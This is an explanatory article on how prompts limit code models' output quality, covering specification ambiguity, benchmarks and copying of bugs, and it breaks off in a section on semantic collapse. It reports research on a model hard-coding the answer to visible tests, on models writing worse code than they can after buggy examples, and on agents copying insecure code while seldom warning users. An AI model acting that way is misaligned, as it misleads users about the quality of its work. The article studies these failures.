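# Code language models as program synthesisers: how the prompt limits the quality and control of generated code

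## What a specification is, and what a prompt specifies

A code language model, or code model, is a language model trained to write program code. It starts from a prompt, which is everything the model receives before it writes, including instructions in ordinary language, existing code, examples and sometimes whole files. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex, the first code model to be widely used. Many people now use code models through coding agents, which run the model in a loop of reading files, running commands and editing code until the model stops.

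Generating code from a prompt is a form of program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a specification, which computer scientists worked on for decades before language models existed. Classical synthesisers needed a specification that a machine could check, but a code model accepts a sentence of English, which rarely specifies everything the program has to do.

The task of removing duplicated numbers from a list shows how easily this happens. It comes from HumanEval, a set of programming problems for testing code models, and *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) uses it to illustrate ambiguous requests. A programmer who asks for duplicates to be removed from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] may want to delete every copy of the 2, which leaves [1, 3, 4], or to keep one copy, which leaves [1,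 2, 3, 4].

### Correctness is relative to a specification

A program can be correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, explains the idea with the greatest common divisor: z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if z divides both and no larger number does. On its own, this definition is mathematics. It becomes a specification when somebody gives it authority over a program, so that the program has to change if the two disagree. If the program outputs 3 for the inputs 12 and 18, where the definition requires 6, its author must repair the program. Somebody who had found the same program and merely guessed that it computed greatest common divisors would drop the guess instead.

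The user's intention is distinct from the specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of customers who want a phone app that filters out calls from call centres. That wish is the intention, and the specification lists what the app must do: keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every so many days, and check each incoming call against it. People revise the specification when it poorly reflects what the customers wanted, since a program may be correct, in that it meets the specification, and still be unwelcome. A requirement is a single condition that the finished program must meet, whether or not the request states it. For example, anyone who asks for duplicates to be removed from a list of numbers probably also expects the remaining numbers to stay in order.

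### Program synthesis before language models

*Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), a survey of the field, describes synthesis as a search for a program that satisfies the user's intent, expressed as constraints. In early methods, the constraint was a complete logical specification. A theorem prover proved the specification and a second step extracted the program from the proof, so the program met the specification by construction. Some later methods pair a generator with a checker. The generator proposes a program that works on a few inputs, and the checker looks for another input on which the program violates the specification. If the checker finds one, the generator adds it to its set of inputs and proposes a new program. The loop repeats until the checker finds no violations.

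These methods were limited to small programs, partly because the search space is enormous. According to the survey, a leading tool of the time could explore a space of 10^79 programs, while finding an expert implementation of MD5, a common hash function, would mean exploring 10^5943. The other problem was that the specification was often as hard to write as the program.

Input-output examples are much easier to supply. Probably the best-known system that works from them is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. The user types the desired result for a row or two, and FlashFill fills in the rest of the column. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the language and algorithm behind it, and *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* sets out the steps. FlashFill uses a small language for cutting and joining strings. For each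 example, it computes the set of all programs in that language that turn the input into the output. It then intersects the sets, adding a conditional where the examples need different treatment, so that every remaining program agrees with every example. Finally, it ranks these programs, preferring simple and general ones, and runs the top-ranked program on the remaining rows.

The ranking is necessary because a great many programs can fit a few examples. To turn "(425)-706-7709" into "425-706-7709", a program might copy the three groups of digits and print hyphens between them, or it might copy "425" and then everything from the first hyphen onwards. These programs would give different results for a number with dots in place of hyphens. For the single example "John Smith" → "Smith, J.", Gulwani and colleagues put the number of consistent programs in the millions. Machine learning supplies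 the ranking in the version that went into Office 2013, according to Microsoft's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*. The developers' prototypes could also highlight rows on which the remaining programs disagree, so that the user could rule out some of them by typing the right answer for such a row.

### Sampling from a code model

A code model does no search of this kind. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one, given all the tokens before it. To write a program, the software draws one token, appends it to the text and draws again. The probability of a whole program y, made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, after a prompt x is therefore a product:

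P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training fixes these probabilities, and nothing in the procedure runs the program or compares it with a condition. Developers can add a check around the model, and coding agents do run tests, but somebody has to supply the specification. If the model writes its own tests, they come from the same distribution as the program.

An example in a prompt consequently shifts the probabilities by some unknown amount, and programs that contradict it remain possible, whereas FlashFill rules out every program that contradicts an example in the spreadsheet. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) found that the shift can be small. The study gave Google language models a short description of a Python task together with up to three assertions, lines of code that state the required output for a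 given input. Going from one assertion to three gained only three more solved problems in a test set of 500, and the paper concluded that the model mostly did not use the assertions to work out what the program should do. Current models are far stronger and may well make better use of examples, but sampling alone still does not enforce them.

When a prompt allows more than one program, what the model learned in training determines which one it produces. Ranking plays this role in FlashFill, but FlashFill ranks only programs that already match the user's examples.

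### Underspecified requests

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, define underspecification formally. A request d admits a set of programs I(d) = {P₁, P₂, …}, each a feasible interpretation of d, and one of them is P*, the program the user wants. The request is underspecified when I(d) contains programs that behave differently. Two programs P and P′ count as the same, even if their code differs, when P(x) = P′(x) for every x in a set of test inputs T. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, use nearly the same criterion, calling a requirement ambiguous for code generation only if two plausible readings give different outputs for at least one input.

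They word the duplicates task as "remove duplicate occurrences, preserving the initial order of the remaining elements", and write code for both readings. One program keeps a number only if it occurs exactly once in the list. The other keeps the first occurrence of each number and skips later ones. Both give the same result on lists without duplicates, such as [1, 2, 3], so a user who tried only such lists would not notice the ambiguity. On [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the first program returns [1, 3, 4] and the second returns [1, 2, 3, 4].

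A user who wants [1, 3, 4] can add that example to the request, which removes the second program from I(d). A logical condition can also remove it. A postcondition is a statement about a program's input and output that must hold after every successful run. Endres and colleagues had GPT-4 write postconditions for the task. One requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input. Another requires the input and the output to contain the same number of distinct values. The table applies both to four possible outputs for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4].

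| Output | Every output number occurs once in the input | Equally many distinct values in input and output |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 4] | holds | fails |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | fails | holds |
| [ ] (empty list) | holds | fails |
| [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] (unchanged) | fails | holds |

Each condition distinguishes the two readings, and a programmer can choose between the conditions without reading any program. But neither is a full specification. A program that always returns an empty list meets the first condition, and a program that does nothing meets the second. To specify the behaviour fully, the condition would have to require that the output consist of exactly those numbers that occur once in the input, in their original order. A single example is weaker still because it constrains the output for only one input.

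The formal definition still relies on somebody to judge which readings are feasible, and it presumes that the user has a definite P* in mind. Gulwani and colleagues observe, however, that users often do not grasp the full scope of what they want until they start working with a programmer or a synthesiser. The person who asked for duplicates to be removed may never have considered what should happen to the 2.

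### Three reasons for a wrong program

Suppose the user wanted [1, 3, 4] and the program returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. The request may have been ambiguous, and the model produced a different member of I(d) from the one the user intended. Better coding skill would not reliably fix this, because the prompt did not contain the information needed to choose between them. Alternatively, the request may have been clear, but the model either could not write the program or could have written it and did not. The output is the same in all three cases, but the remedy might be a better request in the first, a stronger model in the second, and a change in how developers train and prompt the existing model in the third.

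Flaws in the request can account for many of a model's failures. Austin and colleagues noticed that some of their crowd-sourced problems were vague or had odd tests, and edited them by hand. Their largest model solved 63 of 100 problems before the editing and 79 of the same 100 after it. They had changed the text of 56 problems and the tests of 30, so clearer wording explains only part of the gain.

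It is hard to tell whether a model lacks an ability or fails to comply. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues call a model capable of a task if, for instance, better prompting or a little extra training gets it to perform the task. They call the model misaligned with the user's intent if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. Under this last condition, a model that could write the right program but could not recognise the request for it does not count as misaligned.

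Applying the criterion takes more evidence than a single bad program. Austin and colleagues, for example, asked a model for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, and it returned the largest digit in the list. The request was clear enough. They suspect that the model fell back on a far more common exercise, finding the largest number in a list, but one output is not enough to tell whether it could have solved the rarer problem.

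Where the model could comply, the user's concern is controllability, which is how reliably a change in the request produces the corresponding change in the program. Controllability is separate from coding ability. *IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets tasks in eight programming languages and checks both whether the code works and whether it obeys added constraints, such as a naming rule or a particular algorithm. On the English tasks, DeepSeek-R1 passed 43.1% of the correctness checks and 18.8% of the constraint checks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 38.5% and 22.6%. The low pass rates mean little by themselves because the annotators had filtered out the easier questions. The ranking is more informative, since the model that did better on correctness did worse on constraints.

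### How researchers score generated code

Researchers mostly score code by running it against unit tests, small checks that a given input produces the required output. Comparing its text with a reference solution works badly, because two programs with little text in common can behave identically. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones.

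The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. To estimate it for a problem, Chen and colleagues generate n programs (they used 200), count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn at random from the n all fail. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems. If 20 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%. The larger figure helps a user only if something can pick out the good program among the ten, which again takes a specification. For someone who takes the first program that comes, pass@1, often called simply the pass rate, is the figure that counts.

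Three benchmarks recur in this research. HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Austin and colleagues, has 974 short Python tasks written by crowdworkers, each with a brief description and three tests. *LiveCodeBench*, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), collects programming-contest problems with their release dates, so that evaluators can test a model only on problems newer than its training data.

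Good scoring also needs held-out test cases, which the writer of the program never sees. In their MBPP experiments, Austin and colleagues showed the model all three tests. Asked for a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63...), the model once wrote one that returns "true" for 383, the only positive case in the tests, and "false" for everything else. Such hard-coding was rare, and incomplete tests were a bigger problem. One task was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, but no test string contained the character more than twice. All the sampled solutions that the team inspected deleted every occurrence and still passed. When the team wrote harder tests for 50 problems, the number solved fell from 33 to 29, which suggests that about 12% of the apparent solutions were wrong. LiveCodeBench uses about 17 unseen tests per problem.

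A test suite is itself a finite set of examples, so passing it shows only that a program agrees with a partial specification. The suite also reflects one reading of the request. If the tests for the duplicates task require [1, 3, 4], a program that keeps one copy of the 2 fails even if the prompt allowed that result. A pass rate therefore mixes all three reasons for a wrong program. Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that earlier studies could not separate failures caused by deficient models from those caused by uncertain requirements, because none controlled the ambiguity.

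### Agent logic

Most of these test programs are functions that take an input, return an output and finish. Agent logic is the code that decides what an agent does next, including its planning, tool calls, stopping rules and error recovery. Code models can write it as a self-contained program, such as one that chooses moves in a game, or as part of a harness, the program that makes a language model an agent by giving it tools, memory and control flow.

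Requirements for such code concern whole sequences of states. Chen and colleagues mention two types that formal specifications distinguish: safety properties, which require that some bad state never occurs, and liveness properties, which require progress towards a goal. An ordinary request easily omits both. "Retry if a tool call fails" does not specify how many times to retry, or whether to send a payment again when only the confirmation was lost. A program that retries forever and one that gives up after three attempts both satisfy this request, and they behave identically whenever the first call succeeds.

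## Codex in 2021: a model that continues code

Codex was an autocomplete-style model, meaning a code model trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. It had no separate channel for requests, so a programmer who wanted a function wrote the beginning of a Python file, usually the function's name and a docstring (a plain-language description at the top of the function). Codex then produced a likely continuation. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside the programmer's editor, ran on a version of Codex.

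Chen and colleagues built Codex by further training GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model from 2020, on Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They removed files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, which left 159 GB. The filters did not check whether the code worked.

### What the training rewards

Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a file made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

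L = −[log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token the file's author wrote, so predicting the author's mistakes also lowers it. The loss does not depend on whether the program runs or does what its docstring describes.

Docstrings still work as requests, because code that follows a docstring on GitHub usually does roughly what the docstring describes. But that match is only as reliable as the programmers who wrote the training files. When Chen and colleagues trained a second model to write docstrings for finished code, its output included "I just found this function online." Codex also kept generating functions after the requested one, so the researchers' software cut off the output at the first line that began something new.

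### A buggy prefix, step by step

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, give a short example of what this means for a programmer who makes a slip. The docstring describes a function that receives a list of deposits and withdrawals and returns "true" if the account balance ever drops below zero. The programmer has written three lines of it:

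```
balance = 0
for op in operations:
    balance -= op
```

The minus sign is wrong. A deposit of 1 should raise the balance to 1, and here it lowers it to −1.

The model receives the docstring and the three lines as a single string. Nothing in the string marks the docstring as binding or the third line as a draft the programmer would like corrected. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. In ordinary files, a loop that updates a balance under such a description continues with a test for `balance < 0`, which makes that test a likely continuation here. With that test, the finished function returns "true" for [1, 2], even though the account has only received deposits.

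A correct continuation exists. The variable now holds the true balance with its sign reversed, so testing for `balance > 0` would give the right answer for every list. But programmers rarely write code like that, so a model that has learned what they usually write will give it a low probability. CodeGen-2B, the model in the example, did continue differently when the sign was wrong, but its function still failed on [1, 2].

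The slip may also make errors more likely in later code that has nothing to do with the balance, because it suggests that the file's author was careless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of files come from careful authors, who get the next function right 90% of the time, and 20% from careless authors, who get it right 50% of the time. Before the slip, the next function is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. Suppose also that such a slip appears in 1% of careful files and 10% of careless ones. After the slip, the chance that the file is careless rises from 20% to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.008), or about 71%, and the chance that the next function is right falls to about 61%. A model that predicts files well has to behave roughly as if it made this calculation, though it need not do so explicitly.

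An instruction in the prompt is also only evidence about what code comes next. A comment that demands correct code makes correct code more likely only to the extent that such comments tend to precede correct code in the training files. This makes autocomplete a weak way to specify a program, since the user can only supply text that makes the right program more likely.

### What Codex could do

The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample per problem, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program passed the tests for 72.3% of the problems. So on many problems, Codex had a fair chance of writing a correct program but usually wrote an incorrect one.

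Chen and colleagues also looked for requests that Codex handled badly. They wrote 13 simple string operations, such as converting a string to lowercase or removing every third character, and chained them into docstrings of increasing length. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. They note that a human programmer who can manage a chain of two can manage a longer one. The docstrings left little ambiguity about what the code should do, so the failures were mostly due to limits in Codex's ability.

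Codex also attached operations to the wrong variables. One docstring, for the function do_work(x, y, z, w), specified adding 3 to y, subtracting 4 from both x and w, and returning the product of all four numbers. Codex added 3 to y and subtracted 4 from x, but it left w unchanged and returned only z times w. For x = 10, y = 2, z = 5 and w = 6, the right answer is 6 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 300, but the generated function returns 30. The code is tidy and runs without an error, so a user who skimmed it could easily miss the problem.

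### Subtle bugs in the prompt

Those failures show what Codex could not do, but in the same paper the researchers also tested whether it wrote worse code than it could. They wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each of 30 HumanEval problems. The bugs were of a kind common on GitHub, such as an off-by-one error or a single wrong character, and the code usually still ran. For example, one function should list the planets between two given planets, but it returns nothing if the user names the outer planet first.

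They then tested Codex models of several sizes on 158 problems, using three types of prompt. The first placed three solved examples with correct code before the new problem, the second placed three examples with subtle bugs there, and the third had no examples. Some prompts with buggy examples also included the comment "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". The examples never included the problem under test, and the new function did not depend on them.

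Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the comment narrowed the gap only a little. It also did markedly worse with no examples than with correct ones. The gap between the correct and buggy conditions grew with model size, and the paper warns that more data and larger models would probably make the problem worse. This trend is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because a very small model solves few problems under any condition, so its score can't fall far. Still, greater ability clearly did not remove the effect.

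Chen and colleagues call this misalignment rather than incompetence. Their criterion requires that the model can write the better code and can recognise when the user wants it. The experiment meets the first condition fairly well, since the same model solved more of the same problems when the prompt contained correct examples.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. The researchers assumed that a little extra training would enable Codex to detect the comment asking for correct code, and inferred that it could distinguish users who want correct code from users who do not. The assumption is plausible, but they did not report testing it. They also considered whether the buggy examples were so unusual that the model handled them badly, which would be a failure of robustness, but thought this unlikely to matter much because such bugs are common on GitHub. The experiment shows that Codex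 wrote worse code than it could, and provides reasonable but incomplete evidence that the rest of the definition applies.

### Bugs in half-written code

In OpenAI's experiment the bugs were in other, finished functions, but in daily use they are often in the function the programmer is still writing, as in the bank balance example. Dinh and colleagues call this a potential bug, because an unfinished program is not yet correct or incorrect. Let h be the specification, s the first part of a program and c a completion such that s followed by c satisfies h. A potential bug is a small edit that turns s into s′, such that s′ followed by the same c no longer satisfies h.

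The researchers built two datasets on this definition. The first, buggy-HumanEval, has 1,896 cases. They took correct solutions, swapped one operator in each for its opposite (such as + for −), checked that the altered program failed a test, and cut it off somewhere after the change. The second, buggy-FixEval, uses real mistakes from programming contests. It pairs a rejected submission with the accepted one the same person sent later, and keeps the first half of each. The table gives the pass rates of two code models, CodeGen-2B and InCoder-6B.

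| What the model received | CodeGen-2B, buggy-HumanEval | InCoder-6B, buggy-HumanEval | CodeGen-2B, buggy-FixEval | InCoder-6B, buggy-FixEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first part | 54.9% | 50.6% | 37.8% | 32.3% |
| First part with a potential bug | 3.1% | 1.0% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Potential bug, draft removed first | 9.3% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Potential bug, suspicious line rewritten first | 24.9% | 16.4% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
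| Potential bug, finished program repaired afterwards | 23.6% | 25.2% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

The models did better with no draft at all than with a draft containing a single wrong operator. The repair methods recovered up to half of the loss on the artificial bugs, but on the real bugs they did worse than discarding the draft. The repair program for finished code was specialised for faults like wrong operators, which probably explains much of its success on the artificial bugs.

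These drops are far larger than imitation alone would produce. A model that can only add text at the end has to build on the faulty line, and sometimes no sensible continuation can correct the error. The later study is therefore a better guide to what happened when someone requested a completion partway through a flawed draft, but OpenAI's experiment provides stronger evidence that bugs lower the quality of code that does not depend on them.

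### Bugs from the training data

A code model can also reproduce a bug when the prompt contains none. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested Codex on bugs from real Java projects that programmers had fixed by changing a single statement. They prompted Codex with the code before the faulty statement. This code was identical in the buggy and fixed versions, and they compared Codex's continuation with both. In 16,899 cases, the larger of two Codex versions reproduced the known bug 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times. The other continuations matched neither, and a manual check of 401 of them found that about 90% were wrong.

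The dataset contains only places where a human had already made a mistake, so the ratio of two bugs to one fix does not mean that Codex wrote more faulty statements than correct ones in general. All the fixes were public by February 2019, before OpenAI collected its training data, so Codex may well have trained on both the buggy and fixed versions. Codex assigned about the same probability to the bugs and the fixes it produced, so the probabilities did not help distinguish them.

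Adding one comment above the statement lowered the ratio of bugs to fixes. With comments that another program had generated from the fixed code, Codex produced 5,149 fixes and 5,329 bugs, close to one for one. These comments may reveal part of the fix, so the researchers also generated comments from the buggy code. The ratio still fell, from 1.96 without comments to about 1.56. The researchers suggest that commented code leads Codex towards the better code in its training data, which fits the idea of the prompt as evidence about the file. The comments also increased the number of bugs, and most of the change came from continuations that had previously matched neither version.

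Models trained to follow instructions still show this kind of recall. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on seven models, using 546 historical bugs from Java projects. One of the models, GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained for conversation, reproduced the old bug word for word in 27.8% of cases and the fix in 27.7%. When the line it wrote was closer to the bug than to the fix, that line was an exact copy of the bug 82.6% of the time. The bugs come from a widely used public dataset, so memorisation is the likely cause, and the figures probably overstate the risk in unfamiliar code.

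### Training on instructions and on test results

OpenAI tried one remedy in the original Codex paper. Chen and colleagues collected about 50,000 programming problems with tests, from contest websites and open-source projects, and had Codex attempt each one 100 times. If no attempt passed, they discarded the problem as too hard or too ambiguous. They then trained Codex on mostly correct solutions to the remaining problems, still with the objective of imitating code. The resulting model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem, compared with 28.8% for Codex.

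Instruction tuning also changes the form of the training examples. Developers pair each request with a good response, so that the most likely continuation of a request becomes an answer to it. The model can then repair faulty code that an autocomplete-style model would extend in the same pattern. *OctoPack* (2023) introduced a benchmark for such repairs, with a bug in every HumanEval solution and a request to fix it.

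*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measures what models gain and lose from instruction tuning by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of two families of open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. Two of its tests use the same Python classes. In one, the model fills in a single missing line from the code around it. In the other, it writes a whole missing method from a description.

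| Model | Missing line, base | Missing line, tuned | Described method, base | Described method, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 79.9% | 74.9% | 35.9% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 82.5% | 78.8% | 36.1% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 84.2% | 80.1% | 54.8% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 79.9% | 79.5% | 56.6% | 60.4% |

Tuning made the models better at using descriptions and slightly worse at fitting code to its surroundings. The missing-line test counts only exact matches with the original, so a tuned model would lose points for writing a different but equally good line. But most models also got worse on a larger infilling benchmark in four programming languages, where Qwen2.5-Coder 32B fell from 69.7% to 57.4%. Chang and colleagues also repeated the tuning of one 7B model and tested it at 12 stages. It got better at following instructions, while its infilling generally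 got worse. These results show a shift in what the models rely on, but they don't show whether tuned models copy fewer flaws, because none of the tests used surrounding code with planted bugs.

Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, software runs them against tests, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Unlike imitation, this method rewards a program for passing the tests, however little it resembles what people usually write. If the model copies a bug and a test catches it, the model gets no reward. Training doesn't discourage flaws that the tests miss, including many security flaws, because the program works normally until somebody attacks it.

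### Copying by current models

Recent studies have mostly looked for copying in this area. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of commented-out code, which programmers have disabled but left in the file. It has no effect on the program, so it can influence a model only as evidence. They cut defective passages out of 1,000 Python files and put each one back as a comment near the gap. They then had two AI coding tools, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, fill the gap using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both tools produced more defects with these comments than with a random comment or none. Labelling the disabled code as vulnerable made little difference, and explicitly telling the tools to ignore it reduced defects by at most 21.84%. Only 207 of the 1,000 defects were security vulnerabilities, and many of the others concerned maintainability.

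Both models are old, but autocomplete has become more dependent on context. Editors now offer next edit suggestions, which propose changes anywhere in the file, and sometimes in other files, without a request from the user. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, found that the prompts for these suggestions include code that the user has recently viewed and a history of recent edits, even those the user has undone. In one scenario, a programmer types a password into the code and immediately undoes it. The open model behind the Zed editor suggested the deleted password again in every trial. A person would understand from the undo that the programmer didn't want the password there, but in the prompt it appears as text that the user recently wrote. The same model carried an insecure way of building database queries from the edit history into new code in 33% of trials, even though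 the code around the cursor used a safe one.

The closest modern counterpart to OpenAI's experiment is in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026). They chose 20 known memory-handling flaws in large C and C++ projects, removed the code at each site, and had coding agents fill the gap from a short description. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the flaw did not crash it.

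All five agents, including those running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse when the similar code was insecure, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91% to 42%. Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gaps from 25–49 points to 39–55. Warning them not to copy bugs, or giving them a general reminder about security, narrowed the gaps to 11–32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time when the similar code was secure and 68% of the time when it was insecure.

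The effect was much smaller when the agents did not need the existing code. In a second set of tasks, three of the agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated finished ones. Compared with having no finished applications nearby, insecure ones lowered the rate of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. A warning about existing bugs weakened both the good and the bad influence, so the agents seem to have relied less on all existing code instead of separating safe patterns from unsafe ones.

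The flaws that spread were mostly of the same type as those in the neighbouring code. Neighbouring code had little consistent effect when its flaws could not occur in the new application. Current agents therefore seem to use existing code as a template and copy its flaws. The account of Codex above would predict that they treat insecure code as a sign of a careless author and lower their standard in general, and these results count against that.

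The study also provides better evidence than the Codex paper could on whether models are misaligned by OpenAI's definition. Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents whether vulnerable code they had written contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases, so they usually had the relevant knowledge. They also wrote safer code when told to be careful, which suggests that they could distinguish a user who cares about security from one who has not mentioned it. A user who wants consistent style hardly wants a program that crashes on a malicious input, even though the task descriptions did not mention security and programmers usually want new code to match the old. The agents seldom raised this conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

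## An ambiguous request that the model reads the same wrong way every time

An ambiguous request can lead to the wrong program even when the prompt contains no faulty code. Richter and Papadakis illustrate this with task 294 from MBPP, which is to write a function that returns the maximum value in a list of mixed types, such as [3, 7.5, "apple", 5]. The description does not define the maximum of such a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, wrote a function that returns the largest number, in this case 7.5, but the hidden tests require the largest integer, 5.

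The model's reading is reasonable, and many programmers would probably have chosen it too. But the model made the same choice every time Richter and Papadakis repeated the request, so comparing its programs would not have revealed that the description could be read another way.

### Methods that rely on disagreement

Many researchers had expected an ambiguous request to produce varied programs. If a model gives two readings a substantial probability, random sampling should produce programs for both. Early evidence from *StudentEval* (2023), a benchmark of prompts written by students, supported this. Given one prompt that looked fairly clear to human readers, the open model StarCoderBase wrote at least seven functions that behaved differently.

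Behavioural clustering measures this variation by running the sampled programs on the same inputs and grouping those whose outputs all match. Suppose a model writes ten programs to remove duplicates from a list. If seven of them turn [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4] and three turn it into [1, 3, 4], they form two groups.

The simplest use of these groups is to return a program from the largest one. This majority selection assumes that correct programs agree while mistakes differ from sample to sample. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, tried it with 20 programs per task from each of three models. The selected program passed the tests only 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points more often than a single sample. The majority can also be wrong. When asked to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels", DeepSeek-V3 did both, in that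 order, in only 10% of samples. In the other 90%, it swapped the case of consonants alone.

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) proposed asking the user instead. A language model writes some test inputs, and the system makes many more by changing them slightly, such as by adding 1 to an integer or repeating an item in a list. The model writes several programs for the request, and the system runs them on these inputs. If the outputs all match, the system treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise, it groups the programs by their outputs, takes one from each group, and has the model work out which part of the request led to the difference and write questions about it. For a request to sort a list, the question might be whether the order should be ascending or descending. The system adds the user's answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

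With GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 MBPP tasks as ambiguous and generated an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, and the pass rate on the 427 tasks rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The participants learned what each program should do from the task's test cases, which included the expected outputs. Users with a vaguer idea of what they want would probably gain less.

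SpecFix, by Jia and colleagues, rewrites the request without consulting the user. It measures disagreement by semantic entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i. The entropy is zero for a single group and about 0.61 for the seven-to-three split above. SpecFix also checks each group against any input-output examples in the request and selects the largest group that satisfies all of them. If no group does, the model repairs a program until it satisfies them. The model then changes the wording slightly so that the request favours the selected program over the rejected ones. This raised pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP by 2.3 to 5.6 points, depending on the model and benchmark.

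Most of the benefit seems to come from the examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, SpecFix improved the pass rate by 0.9% in relative terms when it only reduced entropy, by 4.2% when it only matched the examples, and by 6.8% as a full system. A task in the same paper shows why entropy alone can fail. The request was to delete repeated connections from a graph, which is ambiguous in the same way as the duplicates task. An example in the request showed that every copy should go, but DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy in all 20 programs. The entropy was zero, so SpecFix found the error only because the example contradicted the programs.

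### Semantic collapse

Richter and Papadakis call it semantic collapse when repeated samples from a model all behave alike although the request allows several behaviours. Let S(d) be the set of distinct behaviours the model produces for a request d. The model has collapsed if S(d) has a single member. The collapse is benign if that member is the behaviour of P*, the program the user wants, and detrimental otherwise. Nobody can tell the two apart from the samples alone, without knowing P*.

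Their procedure for detecting collapse draws one program, then draws more one at a time and compares each one's outputs with the first program's on a set of test inputs. If any output differs, the model has not collapsed on this request and the procedure stops. If it reaches k programs, including the first, and all of them agree, it reports a collapse.

The choice of k determines how much this result means. Suppose the model writes a program with some other behaviour with probability ε. The chance that k independent samples all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. To keep this chance at or below δ, the procedure needs

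k = log(δ) / log(1 − ε)

samples, rounded up. For δ = ε = 0.05, the formula gives 58.4, so k is 59. After 59 programs that all behave alike, one can be 95% confident that the model produces any other behaviour at most 5% of the time. The bound comes from Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*.

Richter and Papadakis mostly used ten samples, which at the same confidence rule out only alternatives with a probability above about 26%. If a model wrote the right program one time in ten, ten samples would miss it 35% of the time. Reducing ε to 1% takes about 300 samples per task. They estimate this would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten samples.

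The result also depends on the test inputs. The main experiments used those from the benchmarks' own tests, which ordinary users would not have.

### How often the models collapsed

Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and the open model Qwen3-32B on HumanEval, MBPP and 182 LiveCodeBench problems released after the models' training data ended. They first used the original problem descriptions, then weakened versions that specified less of the intended behaviour.

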